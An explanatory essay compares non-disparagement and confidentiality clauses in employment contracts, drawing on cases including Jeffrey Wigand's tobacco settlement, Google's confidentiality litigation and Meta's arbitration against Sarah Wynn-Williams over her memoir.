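# Non-disparagement clauses and confidentiality clauses: banning criticism of an employer versus protecting its secrets

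## How a contract can keep an employee silent

Many employers ask workers to promise silence, usually through a confidentiality clause or a non-disparagement clause. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing certain non-public information, whether it makes the company look good or bad. A non-disparagement clause forbids negative statements about the company, usually even if they are true or based on public facts. "Gag clause" can refer to either. A "non-disclosure agreement", or NDA, is strictly a confidentiality agreement, but people often use the term for agreements that ban criticism as well.

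A 1990s settlement between Jeffrey Wigand and the Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation contains a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause within a few lines of each other. Wigand had run research and development at the company, then the third-largest tobacco company in the United States, on a salary of $300,000. The company fired him in March 1993 and sued him some months later for breaching an earlier confidentiality agreement. Wigand settled the suit, which threatened his medical benefits at a time when one of his daughters had spina bifida, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, a magazine profile of him (Brenner, 1996).

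*Promises of Silence* (Garfield, 1998), a law-review study of such contracts, reprinted the text. Wigand accepted that "any and all information" he had acquired through the job, "whether privileged, confidential, trade secrets or any other information", was confidential and belonged to the company, and he promised to disclose none of it. He also promised to make no statement that could disparage the company, its employees or its products, or "otherwise reflect negatively" on the company or its products. Even praising a colleague's unpublished experiment would have broken the confidentiality promise, because he had learned of the experiment through the job. If he had repeated the public health warnings about cigarettes, he would have revealed no secret, but on the contract's wording he would still have disparaged the company's products by making them look bad.

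### When people sign, and what they get

Some employees agree to a non-disparagement clause when they are hired. Lothamer Tax Resolution, a tax services company, hired a man named Kimmel in June 2024 to improve its software. His employment agreement barred "negative comments" about the company, its officers and its employees, and it listed places where he could not make them, including Facebook, Google Reviews and the Better Business Bureau. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Injunction Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Contract Provision Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reprints much of the later court opinion about the clause.

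Other employees sign a severance agreement when they leave a job. This contract usually pays them in return for a release of claims (a promise not to sue), and often requires their silence too. Sarah Wynn-Williams, director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), signed one in September 2017 after the company fired her.

Wigand signed his agreement at a third point, when settling a dispute. So did Ronald Elwell, a General Motors safety engineer whose case Garfield also describes. Elwell had worked there for 28 years and had analysed fires in the company's pickup trucks. He and General Motors sued each other, and in the settlement he agreed to a permanent court order that barred him from testifying in cases about the company's vehicles without its written permission. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that the Michigan court that issued the order could not exempt him from subpoenas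 in other states.

A promise of silence generally binds only if the person who makes it gets something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. For a new employee, that is the job. Hilden, a former First Amendment lawyer, doubts in the column *Defending First Amendment Rights in the Workplace* that applicants have much choice, because where such clauses are common, anyone who refuses to sign loses the job and is marked as a future leaker. An employee who is leaving or settling a dispute usually gets money or benefits. *Fighting Back* (Shepard, 1996), an article on companies' legal tactics against the press, reports that Brown & Williamson agreed to a year of health insurance for Wigand's family. Since the company's lawsuit had threatened his medical benefits, part of what he got for his silence may have been something he already had. Employers have also made earned pay depend on silence,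 as OpenAI did until 2024 with departing employees' vested equity (shares or similar interests they had already earned).

### What a breach can cost

An employer that sues for ordinary damages must prove the size of its loss with reasonable certainty and show that the loss was foreseeable when the parties signed the contract. Garfield notes that courts in contract cases also typically award nothing for a damaged reputation. That is a problem for a company suing over disparagement.

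He finds a further limit in an English case of 1920, *Weld-Blundell v. Stephens*. An accountant carelessly left a client's libellous letter where others could find it, and the people it libelled sued the client and won. The House of Lords refused to make the accountant reimburse the client, because the client's own wrongdoing had caused the loss. On that reasoning, a manufacturer that had paid an injured customer to keep quiet could not charge the customer, who later spoke out, for the cost of lawsuits by other people hurt by the product.

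Because losses from a breach are hard to prove, drafters write a fixed sum into the contract. Courts will enforce these "liquidated damages" only if the figure is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta is demanding $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the company also wants compensatory and punitive damages and any proceeds of her book that came from breaches.

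That claim is before an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the contract requires the parties to use instead of a court. Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, in March 2025, and Meta filed for arbitration the same day. According to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026), an emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book and from saying anything "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental" about the company. The writers' organisation PEN America pointed out that the order applied whether her allegations were true or false. Her complaint alleges that Meta had sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years, and the arbitrator ruled without hearing her.

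In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta. According to her lawyers' statement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), she is mainly asking the court to vacate the arbitrator's interim order and declare the non-disparagement and arbitration provisions unenforceable. Meta says that her book is full of inaccuracies and that she is using the legal process to sell it.

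Courts can order an employee to stay silent by issuing an injunction. A Kentucky judge put Wigand under a temporary restraining order, and his lawyers complained that it had run for four months without a judge reviewing the contract behind it. Kimmel lost his job at Lothamer in March 2025, and the company sued him for breach of contract, unauthorised computer access and trade secret infringement. He then posted an article on LinkedIn that criticised the company's data security and gave details of its system. The court found a breach and ordered him to take the post down.

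An employee who breaks a contract by speaking can also lose the money the speech earned. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing for review before publication, but he published a book without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government conceded that the book contained no confidential information.

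### What the law forbids without a contract

Even an employee who has signed nothing faces legal limits on what they can say. Like everyone else, employees are liable for defamation, which is damaging a reputation with a false statement of fact. The law also protects trade secrets, which are pieces of information that have economic value because they are not generally known and that their owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anyone who obtains such information legitimately may use it, but it is unlawful to take it by theft or espionage, or to disclose it in breach of a confidential relationship, which employment often is.

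Employees also owe their employer loyalty while they work there. In 1994 the meat packer Federal Beef Processors sued CBS after a company employee filmed the boning room for the network with a hidden camera. Shepard lists the company's claims, which included breach of the duty of loyalty and violation of trade secrets law. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, and the company failed to keep the film off the air.

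Hilden concludes from these background duties that employers do not need the contracts at all, which goes too far for confidentiality clauses. A company has to take reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets, and a signed agreement is one of the usual steps. It can also show the employee what the company regards as confidential. Her argument has more force against clauses as wide as Wigand's. His settlement invoked a former officer's fiduciary duty, which the law recognises, but stretched it to cover all the information he had picked up at work. Her argument is strongest against non-disparagement clauses, because truth is a defence to defamation but ordinarily not to breaking a promise not to criticise. The contract therefore makes the employee liable for true remarks that defamation law would allow.

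### Why the First Amendment seldom decides these cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments, but not private companies, from abridging the freedom of speech. However, a judge who orders a former employee to keep a promise of silence is part of the government. Lawyers dispute whether enforcing such a private promise counts as "state action", the exercise of government power to which the Constitution applies.

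The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1991). Dan Cohen, who was active in a 1982 election campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about a rival candidate in return for a promise of anonymity. Two newspapers named him anyway, and his employer fired him. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not bar his claim, because a general law requiring people to keep their promises also applies to the press, and the limits on publication were "self-imposed".

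Cohen's claim rested on promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that somebody relied on even though there was no contract. The Court found state action there, but it described the doctrine as creating obligations "never explicitly assumed by the parties". That phrase could be read to mean that enforcing a real contract, whose duties the parties do assume, would involve no state action. Garfield doubts this distinction because contract law also binds people by what a reasonable observer would think they meant, and because in both kinds of case the state is stopping or punishing somebody who wants to speak. He compares *Barrows v. Jackson* (1953), in which the Supreme Court found state action in a damages suit against a homeowner who had broken a covenant not to sell to non-white buyers.

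Lower courts have disagreed. Chief Judge Hala Jarbou, who decided Kimmel's case in August 2025, called the question "not well-settled" but found she did not have to answer it, because people can waive constitutional rights if they do so knowingly, voluntarily and intelligently. Kimmel had signed the contract and alleged no coercion, so she found, on the evidence at that stage, that he had waived his right to make the comments. The professor who posted her opinion on The Volokh Conspiracy believes that such injunctions are state action but still constitutional.

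Garfield would make waiver harder to prove, because a promise of silence also deprives the people who would have listened. Some courts refuse to enforce a waiver that harms the public interest. Still, the employee usually loses on either theory. Freedom Forum's *Can Nondisclosure Agreements Violate the First Amendment?*, a guide for general readers, states without qualification that the First Amendment does not apply to private non-disclosure agreements. That is close enough as a prediction of who will win, but it treats as settled a point of law that judges have left open.

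Contract law's public policy defence may also free an employee from such a clause. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract term when the public interest against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, which they decide case by case. For example, they will not enforce a promise to conceal a crime. But Garfield found in 1998 that courts had not used this power to police contracts for their effect on speech. Gordon (2019), in *Speech, Silence, and Structure*, was still urging state courts to recognise a public policy of free expression that would void some non-disclosure agreements.

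### The interview that CBS withdrew

Fear of legal consequences can keep employees silent even when the clause could not be enforced. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Employees who stay quiet never learn whether a legal defence would have worked. The fear can also affect people who signed nothing, as it did at the television network CBS in 1995.

Lowell Bergman, a producer on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, met Wigand in February 1994. Wigand's agreement made him reluctant to discuss Brown & Williamson, and at first he only helped Bergman interpret documents from another tobacco company, for a $12,000 fee. He changed his mind after Brown & Williamson stopped providing his health insurance. In an interview recorded in August 1995, he told the correspondent Mike Wallace that cigarette makers were in the "nicotine-delivery business". He also alleged that Brown & Williamson had knowingly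 used a cancer-causing additive in pipe tobacco and had dropped work on a safer cigarette. Bergman was still checking these claims in early November and expected to need another month or two. CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, then intervened, and management ordered the programme to drop the story.

Kaden feared a suit for tortious interference, the wrong of inducing somebody to break a contract with a third party, rather than one for libel. Such a claim looked weak on precedent. According to a column in the New York Law Journal, apparently nobody had ever sued a news organisation on that ground alone for publishing something. But CBS had particular reasons to be nervous. It had paid Wigand for earlier work and had promised to protect him financially if anyone sued him for libel, and a court might have seen either as an inducement. It had also lost a $3 million libel case to Brown & Williamson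 in the 1980s, and it was about to merge with Westinghouse, a deal that stood to benefit Kaden and other executives. CBS denied that the merger had played any part.

Nobody can be liable for interfering with a contract that no court would enforce. The network's risk therefore depended on whether Wigand's broad promise was valid. According to Garfield, lawyers at the time paid little attention to that question.

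The silence ended on 17 November, when the *New York Daily News*, which had obtained a transcript, published Wigand's name and allegations. Brown & Williamson called that publication a further interference with its contract rights, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Four days later the company sued Wigand for fraud, theft and breach of contract. On 26 January 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* printed extracts from testimony he had given in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco companies. CBS showed part of the interview that evening and broadcast it in full on 4 February, according to CBS News' retrospective *60 Minutes' most famous whistleblower* (2016). Wigand remained exposed to the industry's lawsuits until June 1997, when a wider tobacco agreement freed him from them, according to PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*.

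## What confidentiality clauses forbid, and why they are accepted

A confidentiality clause covers information based on where the employee got it and whether outsiders already know it. In the 2010s Google gave new employees an agreement that covered everything about the company and its business that was "not generally known", as a San Francisco Superior Court judge described it in *Doe v. Google* (2022). The agreement barred employees from praising an unreleased product as well as from criticizing it, as did Wigand's promise to Brown & Williamson. But it did not bar them from repeating a damning newspaper article about Google.

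Most of these clauses forbid using the information as well as revealing it. Hrdy and Seaman therefore consider the name "non-disclosure agreement" misleading in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Yale Law Journal, 2024). They cite a "Non-Disclosure" provision at Molnlycke Health Care that also permanently barred an employee from making "any use of" the company's secret information. Employers have reason to ask for this, because a rival product built on a secret process can easily reveal the process. But employees who change jobs still remember the information and may use it without meaning to.

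A survey that Hrdy and Seaman cite estimated that 57% of US employees in 2017 had definitely or probably signed a confidentiality agreement. Another 8.5% did not know whether they had. *Supporting Market Accountability, Workplace Equity, and Fair Competition* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) reports a range of 33% to 57% across studies.

### What counts as a trade secret

Employers have their strongest claim to silence when the information is a trade secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify, written down or not, but the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

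Suppose an AI developer has found a cheaper way to train its models and has not published it. The method is technical information, which the company keeps on restricted servers and shows only to a small team who have all signed confidentiality agreements. These measures only have to be reasonable given what they cost and what they protect. Competitors would save money if they knew the method, and they cannot work it out by studying the finished model. The method is therefore a trade secret, and an employee who discloses it to a rival is liable even without a contract.

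Now suppose newspapers have reported that the same company dismissed its head of research. Even if the company tried hard to keep this quiet and the news hurt it, the fact has no value that comes from secrecy, because competitors can read it too. Marking the dismissal letter "confidential" would not change that. Publication can cast doubt even on famous secrets. Judges still cite the Coca-Cola recipe as a model trade secret, although a 2011 radio programme suggested that a newspaper had printed the original in 1979.

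American courts hold that an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience cannot be a trade secret, even if the employer paid for the training. The statute does not spell out this limit. An engineer on the imaginary team above could not take the method to her next job, but she could use her improved skill at running experiments there. In practice, it is often hard to separate the method from the skill.

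Trade secret law is also stronger than a contract. It applies to people who never signed anything, such as a rival that knowingly buys a stolen process, and it allows larger damages and even criminal penalties. Employers still want a contract because, if a judge decides that the information was not a trade secret, they can win by showing that the employee broke the agreement.

### The reasons for accepting secrecy

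The usual economic argument for secrecy is that a company will spend less on research if a departing employee can hand the results to a competitor that paid for none of it. Hrdy and Seaman accept the logic but call this justification "speculative and hard to prove", since nobody can observe how much research companies would have done without secrecy. California, however, refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020) cites scholars who credit that policy with helping Silicon Valley succeed. This suggests that an industry can keep investing even when departing employees take a good deal of know-how with them, though it doesn't show that companies could do without trade secrets, which California also protects.

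Secrecy also makes it possible to sell information. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a new process to a manufacturer. Without some protection, she must either ask the manufacturer to buy the process without knowing what it is or reveal it before being paid. If the manufacturer first promises not to use or reveal what it learns, she can safely explain the process.

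Arrow's problem is a good reason for two companies to sign an agreement before they negotiate, usually with lawyers on both sides. It is a weaker reason for binding employees, who are not trying to buy their employer's secrets. But it applies to them indirectly, because most agreements between businesses, according to one scholar Hrdy and Seaman cite, let a company show its partner's information only to employees who have promised equally strict confidentiality. That justifies a clause covering the partner's information, but not one covering everything the employee learns at work.

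Colleagues also need to talk to each other. Without legal protection, an employer would have reason to tell each worker as little as possible and to spend heavily on locks and surveillance. A promise of confidentiality lets the employer share information more freely. It is uncertain how much more, because employers often restrict information among their own staff anyway. Google had a confidentiality agreement with its staff and still kept a "Need-To-Know" class of information for authorised people with a specific purpose. A very broad clause may reduce useful conversation, because employees who cannot tell what it covers may avoid harmless subjects.

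Privacy is another reason to accept confidentiality clauses, because it protects people other than the employer. Hospital patients benefit when staff keep their records private, even if those records would be worthless to a competitor. A clause can therefore reasonably cover some information that is not a trade secret. But a company may invoke other people's privacy to protect itself. Google's "Need-To-Know" class included records of pay and performance, and employees who sued the company argued that this stopped them from disclosing their own wages. California law forbids employers to impose such a ban. Women's groups had urged the legislature to protect conversations about pay, since people who cannot compare their pay have trouble proving sex discrimination. The San Francisco judge could not tell from Google's guidelines whether they restricted the company's employment data, an employee's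 own data, or both.

Some information would help a thief or an attacker, such as an alarm code or the details of an unrepaired software flaw. Here too, secrecy can protect customers as well as the company. But it can also leave customers exposed to a danger they don't know about, and it reduces the pressure on the company to repair the flaw. Security is therefore a reason to keep the details from the public for a while, but not from a regulator who could order a repair. That reason usually no longer applies once the flaw is repaired.

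### Bok on the ethics of secrets

The philosopher Sissela Bok examined trade and corporate secrecy in *Secrets* (1983). In her earlier book on lying, she had assumed that lies are wrong unless justified. She did not assume this about secrecy, which she thought could "protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others", as quoted by Kirkus Reviews. According to the reviewer, she tended to mistrust secrecy in the public sphere, and she found pervasive stifling of information in her chapters on corporate, scientific and military secrets.

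Bok defended some control over secrecy by appealing to human autonomy. In an extract that Lee reprints in *Bok*, she argues that people need this control to protect their identity, plans, actions and property, and that without it they "could not remain either sane or free". Only part of this argument applies to a company. A company has plans and property, so it can ask employees not to reveal next year's product or an unpublished process. But it has no inner life, so it cannot claim the privacy that a person can claim over a diary or an illness.

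Bok also gave weight to the promise itself. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarises her view that someone who pledges silence gives up some of their freedom of action. This helps to explain why breaking a confidence can be wrong even if the secret was trivial. But she was writing about personal and professional confidences, such as those a client shares with a lawyer, and she thought professional confidentiality carried extra weight because it is useful to individuals and to society. An employer claiming the same extra weight for its clause would have to show a similar benefit, which would be easier for customers' records than for an embarrassing internal report.

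### Clauses that cover more than secrets

All these arguments concern information that outsiders do not have and that is valuable, personal or dangerous. Many contracts cover much more. Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 agreements between employers and individual workers from federal trade secret lawsuits filed in the year after the 2016 Act took effect. Of these, 97% covered "confidential" information, a word that most courts do not limit to trade secrets. About 40% excluded no category of information, not even facts that were already public. Only 18 of the 446 excluded the employee's general skills, knowledge and experience.

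About 93% of the agreements set no time limit, so on paper they bound the employee for life. Most provided for an injunction, and nearly half made the employee liable for the employer's legal fees. Only 4% fixed a sum the employee would owe for a breach, the kind of payment Meta is now demanding from Sarah Wynn-Williams.

Hrdy and Seaman concede that companies that sue their former employees may write harsher contracts than other companies do, but they doubt that this explains their results. Their sample also misses disputes that went to arbitration or settled before anyone sued. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the contracts employers try to enforce in court than to those most workers sign.

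Courts have usually enforced these agreements. Many courts sort information into trade secrets, other confidential information and general skill, and let a contract protect the first two. But judges do not always look closely at which information belongs in which group. In *Orthofix v. Hunter* (2015), a medical-device salesman had promised never to use or disclose "any confidential information" he acquired in the job. He left for a competitor, and Orthofix accused him of taking customer lists, prices and notes on doctors' schedules and prescribing habits. The trial court found no trade secrets and refused to enforce the clause because it thought the company was really objecting to his use of his skills and know-how. A federal appeals court reversed that decision with little analysis.

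Other courts have been stricter. In 2009, a Virginia court rejected a clause that barred a Lasership employee for life from disclosing any information about the company's business to anyone. A clause that broad can also work as a ban on criticism, since most informed criticism of an employer draws on what the critic learned at work. Hrdy and Seaman would reverse the usual rule. They argue that if a clause goes beyond trade secrets, the employer should have to prove that it protects information that is really secret and that it does not stop the employee from competing. The duty of confidentiality would end once the information became public.

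### When secrecy prevents an employee from working

California courts have gone furthest in this direction, using the state's ban on contracts that restrain people from working in their profession. The plaintiff in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), Richard Brown, had traded shares at TGS for more than ten years using statistical arbitrage, a highly computerised strategy. TGS dismissed him without cause in 2016, which let him keep two bonuses he had earned but not yet received. He then sued for a ruling that he could compete with the company without risking the bonuses.

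The company replied that it would not enforce his non-compete clause, but that he had already forfeited the bonuses by breaching confidentiality. It based this claim on a draft separation agreement he had filed with his lawsuit, which disclosed the names of clients and the bonus formula, according to the summary in Justia's *Brown v. TGS Management Co., LLC*. An arbitrator sided with TGS and awarded it more than $2 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Quant Firm Employee's Noncompete Suit Revived in California* (2020).

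The appeals court threw out the award. Brown's contract treated as confidential any information "used or usable in" the company's business, and defined that business to include analysing and trading securities. It exempted information generally known in the industry, but the judges found this exemption useless to Brown because statistical arbitrage makes money only if other traders do not know the methods behind it. The contract also exempted what he had known before he joined, but only if he had written records to prove it, a condition the court thought absurd. The court concluded that the clauses barred him for life from working in his field and were void.

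In *the risks of overbroad confidentiality commitments*, a commentary on a California ruling of this type, the law firm Freshfields objects that the statute makes a contract void only "to that extent". On this reading, a court should remove the excessive part and enforce the rest. The wording supports the objection. But if courts only removed the excessive parts, an employer would lose nothing by writing these clauses as broadly as possible, and employees who could not afford a lawsuit would keep obeying the original text.

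In January 2022 the San Francisco judge applied *Brown* to Google. The company pointed out that its agreement did not explicitly forbid employees to use their skills or describe their experience to a new employer. The judge replied that the law did not require an explicit ban. Google's definition was narrower than the one in *Brown*, since it covered information about Google rather than a whole industry, but the judge still found it broad enough to work as a hidden non-compete and held the agreement void on that ground.

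A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and judges in California have since disagreed. Hecht and Koorn's *The (Less-Than-Golden) State of Confidentiality Provisions in California* describes a federal decision of March 2025, *3D Systems v. Wynne*, that appeared to forbid any clause not limited to trade secrets. A month later, another federal court upheld a clause it called broad, but not broad enough to be void. *Brown* itself allowed for a "properly drawn" agreement that preserves the employee's right to compete. California employers can therefore still protect confidential information that is not a trade secret, but defining that information too loosely is risky.

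### What the Google case left open about whistleblowing

The Google lawsuit began with a worker at Nest, a company Google owned. Google fired him in 2016 for posting complaints about Nest's management on Facebook, according to *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (Albergotti, 2023). Google reinstated him two months later, but he sued that December and other workers joined him. They claimed that Google's confidentiality rules stopped them from competing, reporting wrongdoing and speaking freely. They said the rules even barred them from writing a novel about Silicon Valley or reassuring their parents that they earned enough to pay their bills.

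A trial judge dismissed these claims, ruling that federal labour law displaced them. The California Court of Appeal revived them in September 2020, holding that the workers could bring them under state law. It did not decide whether Google had broken that law.

The whistleblowing claims rested mainly on a California statute that forbids employers to stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the government, or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with them. In the proceedings that led to the January 2022 ruling, the judge refused the workers' request to find, without a trial, that Google's documents broke this law on their face. Although the confidentiality section, read alone, seemed to restrict reports of lawbreaking, another section allowed employees to file complaints with any government agency or give it relevant information, and the workers had not shown that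 this exception was unlawful. The company's code of conduct also told employees to report violations to a hotline, a manager or human resources.

The judge also examined a training course called "You Said What?!". In one exercise, a fictional employee drafts an email to his manager because he worries that Google is rushing an unsafe product to market. The course told trainees to delete a passage predicting that Google would "get sued left and right". The judge saw this as advice on avoiding legal liability, and noted that the employee still raised his concern. That reading is fair, but the exercise also taught employees to keep their bluntest warnings out of writing.

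The refusal meant that the workers had not proved their case from the documents alone, not that Google had treated whistleblowers lawfully. The workers had also alleged that Google made the carve-outs meaningless in practice by threatening employees who disclosed anything at all, and the ruling did not settle whether that was true. It also did not decide whether an employee could take concerns to a journalist, since the whistleblowing laws in dispute protected reports to the authorities and to people inside the company. Separate federal rules give some immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence.

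The case ended in a $27 million settlement, which a judge approved in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023). After $9 million in legal fees and other deductions, three-quarters of the remainder went to the state and the rest to 96,939 workers, who were to receive between $20 and $79 each. California's labour agency credited the settlement with getting Google to change its policies and notify employees of their rights. Google admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its policies had never unlawfully stopped employees from discussing their working conditions or reporting legal violations.

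## What non-disparagement clauses forbid, and why employers want them

A non-disparagement clause forbids remarks because they are negative, regardless of where the information came from. When Sarah Wynn-Williams left Facebook in 2017, she agreed not to make any "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company to anyone. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta, quotes the clause at length.

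Under that wording, she could tell a conference that Facebook's advertising tools were excellent but not that they were overpriced, even if the prices were public. If a newspaper reported that a regulator had fined the company and she told a friend the fine was deserved, she would break the promise by making a critical comment about Facebook to another person, even though she had revealed nothing.

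### How the clause differs from defamation law

Defamation law also protects reputations, but in the United States a defamation claim is much harder to win than a claim under a non-disparagement clause, because the statement has to be false. If an employee writes about a crude email that her manager really did send her, the manager cannot win a defamation case, but she would still have broken a clause like Facebook's.

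Defamation also requires a statement of fact. The title of Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, is a judgement about the people in it, and a court could hardly rule it true or false. Such opinions are generally not defamatory unless they imply a false claim of fact. A ban on "critical" comments covers them too, and most criticism is at least partly opinion.

Defamation law also requires proof of fault. Public figures must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a rule that grew out of the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Private individuals usually have to prove at least carelessness. But an employee can breach a non-disparagement clause even if she has checked every fact.

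A defamation claimant normally has to show harm to reputation, although courts presume it for some serious accusations. A complaint to one sceptical friend may breach a non-disparagement clause even if it does no harm to the employer's reputation.

Defamation law already covers damaging false statements made with enough fault, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds a ban on true statements and honest opinions. It also covers honest mistakes, and it makes it easier to take legal action over false statements because the employer no longer has to prove they are false.

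### What the drafter decides

A clause can be narrower than this. Lawyers also use "disparagement" for a wrong called trade libel, which covers only false statements about somebody's goods or business. A contract could borrow that meaning and forbid only statements that the employee knows to be false. Facebook's clause was broader because it added "critical" and "otherwise detrimental". Wigand's was similarly broad, covering anything that might "reflect negatively" on his employer. "Detrimental" is the broadest of these terms, since telling an investor that a product will be late could be detrimental to a company even if the speaker thinks the delay was sensible.

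The drafter also chooses which people and subjects the clause covers. Facebook's clause for Wynn-Williams covered the company, all its officers, directors and employees, its present and future products, its finances and management, and the circumstances of her departure. She could have criticised the company's policy in China if the clause had covered only her departure, or its products if it had covered only named executives.

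The passage her complaint quotes sets no end date, and Meta enforced it more than seven years after she signed. A clause this broad can count against an employer. In 2021 an arbitrator ruled against Donald Trump's campaign in a dispute with his former adviser Omarosa Manigault Newman over her book *Unhinged*. According to Legal Talk Network (2021), citing a news report, the arbitrator thought the agreement went too far by forbidding her for life to criticise Trump, his family or their businesses. People called the agreement an NDA, but the ban on criticism was a non-disparagement clause.

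Some clauses bind both sides. Facebook promised not to issue public or internal statements that disparaged or criticized Wynn-Williams, a narrower promise than hers, which covered anything she said to anyone. On 10 March 2025, the day before her book came out, a Meta spokesman posted that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". In her complaint, she calls this post a violation. Meta could reply that she broke the agreement first, which may release the company from its own promises. But she alleges that the company had already broken the agreement in 2017 and 2018 by refusing to repay about $311,000 in business expenses.

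Exceptions can be narrower than they look. Facebook's contract allowed "good faith expressions of opinion" offered in a later job or business venture, provided they were not disparaging and did not rely on confidential information. Since the exception does not repeat the word "critical", it seems to permit a professional opinion that is critical but not disparaging, though the clause gives no test for distinguishing criticism from disparagement. The exception does not help a former employee who wants to write a memoir about what she saw.

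When the penalty is a fixed sum per violation, such as the $50,000 Meta is claiming, an employee owes as much for a mild complaint as for a grave accusation. It is also unclear how to count the violations in a book, which might contain hundreds of critical sentences, and an employee who cannot work out what she might owe has good reason to say nothing.

### Why employers ask for it

Employers often want a non-disparagement clause to end a dispute. A company that pays a departing employee to drop her claims does not want her to repeat them in the newspapers. The employee may want the matter closed too, especially if the company promises to say nothing bad about her to future employers. This is a good reason for a clause that binds both sides and concerns the dispute they have settled. It does not justify a clause that covers products the company has not yet released, or one that binds somebody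 like Kimmel, who signed when he was hired and had no dispute to settle.

A clause also saves the employer from having to bring a defamation case. Such a case can take years, make the allegations better known and end in a judgment that the former employee cannot pay. An employer that cannot prove fault may lose even if the statement was false. Judges are also very reluctant to stop people from speaking before a trial has shown that their speech is unlawful.

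Meta's response to *Careless People* shows how much easier it can be to use a non-disparagement clause than to sue for defamation. On 6 March 2025 Meta's lawyers warned the book's publisher, Macmillan, about defamation. The next day, four days before publication, the company began an arbitration against Wynn-Williams and Macmillan based on the clause. By 12 March it had an order against her. As of June 2026 it had not brought a defamation claim.

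The contract gave Meta a quicker route than proving the book false, whether or not the book was accurate, so Meta's choice of that route doesn't show that it knew it would lose on the truth, as Wynn-Williams infers. Still, the requirement to prove falsity exists to protect people who tell the truth. An employer that objects only to the expense of litigating false statements could ask for a clause that bans them and sends disputes about them to a quick hearing, so it would need some other justification for banning true statements.

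One possible reason for these clauses is that readers tend to believe insiders and usually cannot check their accounts. A former employee with a grudge can therefore do more damage than an ordinary critic, perhaps by describing one bad meeting accurately and leaving out ten good ones. The company may be unable to answer without revealing confidential business or another employee's personnel file, and defamation law deals poorly with accounts that mislead by omission. But insiders are also the people most likely to know about misconduct, so a clause that silences them removes the best-informed criticism along with the most unfair. Companies can usually answer in general terms, as Meta did when it called the book false, and readers can take into account that the author was fired.

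Employers also have managers to protect. A middle manager whom a former colleague accuses of bullying has no press office, and the accusation may follow him to his next job even if an investigation cleared him. He could sue for defamation, but few people can afford to. A non-disparagement clause protects him, but it also protects a manager who did what the employee says he did. Wynn-Williams accuses Joel Kaplan, her former supervisor, of sexual harassment. Meta says that an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. The clause would have barred her from repeating them whether or not they were true. Facebook's clause also banned criticism of the company's products and finances, which concern for individual managers cannot justify.

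Employees can sell a promise not to criticise their employer. If the law refused to enforce it, employers would have less reason to pay for it, and some people who have no wish to criticise anyone would lose money. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* that, according to Meta, Wynn-Williams accepted $780,000. A sum that large suggests that she was paid something for her silence.

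But it is hard to tell what the money was for. An employer offering severance is normally paying for a release of legal claims as well. Wynn-Williams also says she had to sign to keep her family's health cover and to seek repayment of more than $300,000 she had spent on the company's behalf. She had lost 13,167 unvested share units along with her job, and was still ill after a dangerous childbirth. If her account is right, part of what the company offered was money it already owed her. The argument that an employee was paid to accept the clause is strongest when she has a lawyer, other income and a separate price for the clause, so that she can refuse it and still collect the rest.

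### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

For years after she left, Wynn-Williams said little publicly about what she had seen. She says two announcements changed her mind. In 2018 Facebook said it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them from discussing workplace conduct.

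Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the second statement as a commitment not to enforce such clauses in any circumstances. But the words she quotes concern only what Meta required of its personnel, and they don't mention severance agreements it had already signed. A former employee could reasonably have been encouraged by them, but treating them as a release was risky.

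Meta asked the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, to stop the book's publication. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the publisher, Macmillan, attended the hearing and argued that the agreement did not bind it. Gowen accepted that he had no power over Macmillan because it had never signed the agreement, so the book went on sale.

He did bar the author from criticising Meta or promoting her book. His order also required her, as far as she could, to stop distributing the book and to retract her earlier critical comments, and it applied to her lawyers and agents too. The contract had not mentioned promotion or retraction. The order kept the contract's exceptions to the ban on critical comments but included none to the ban on promotion.

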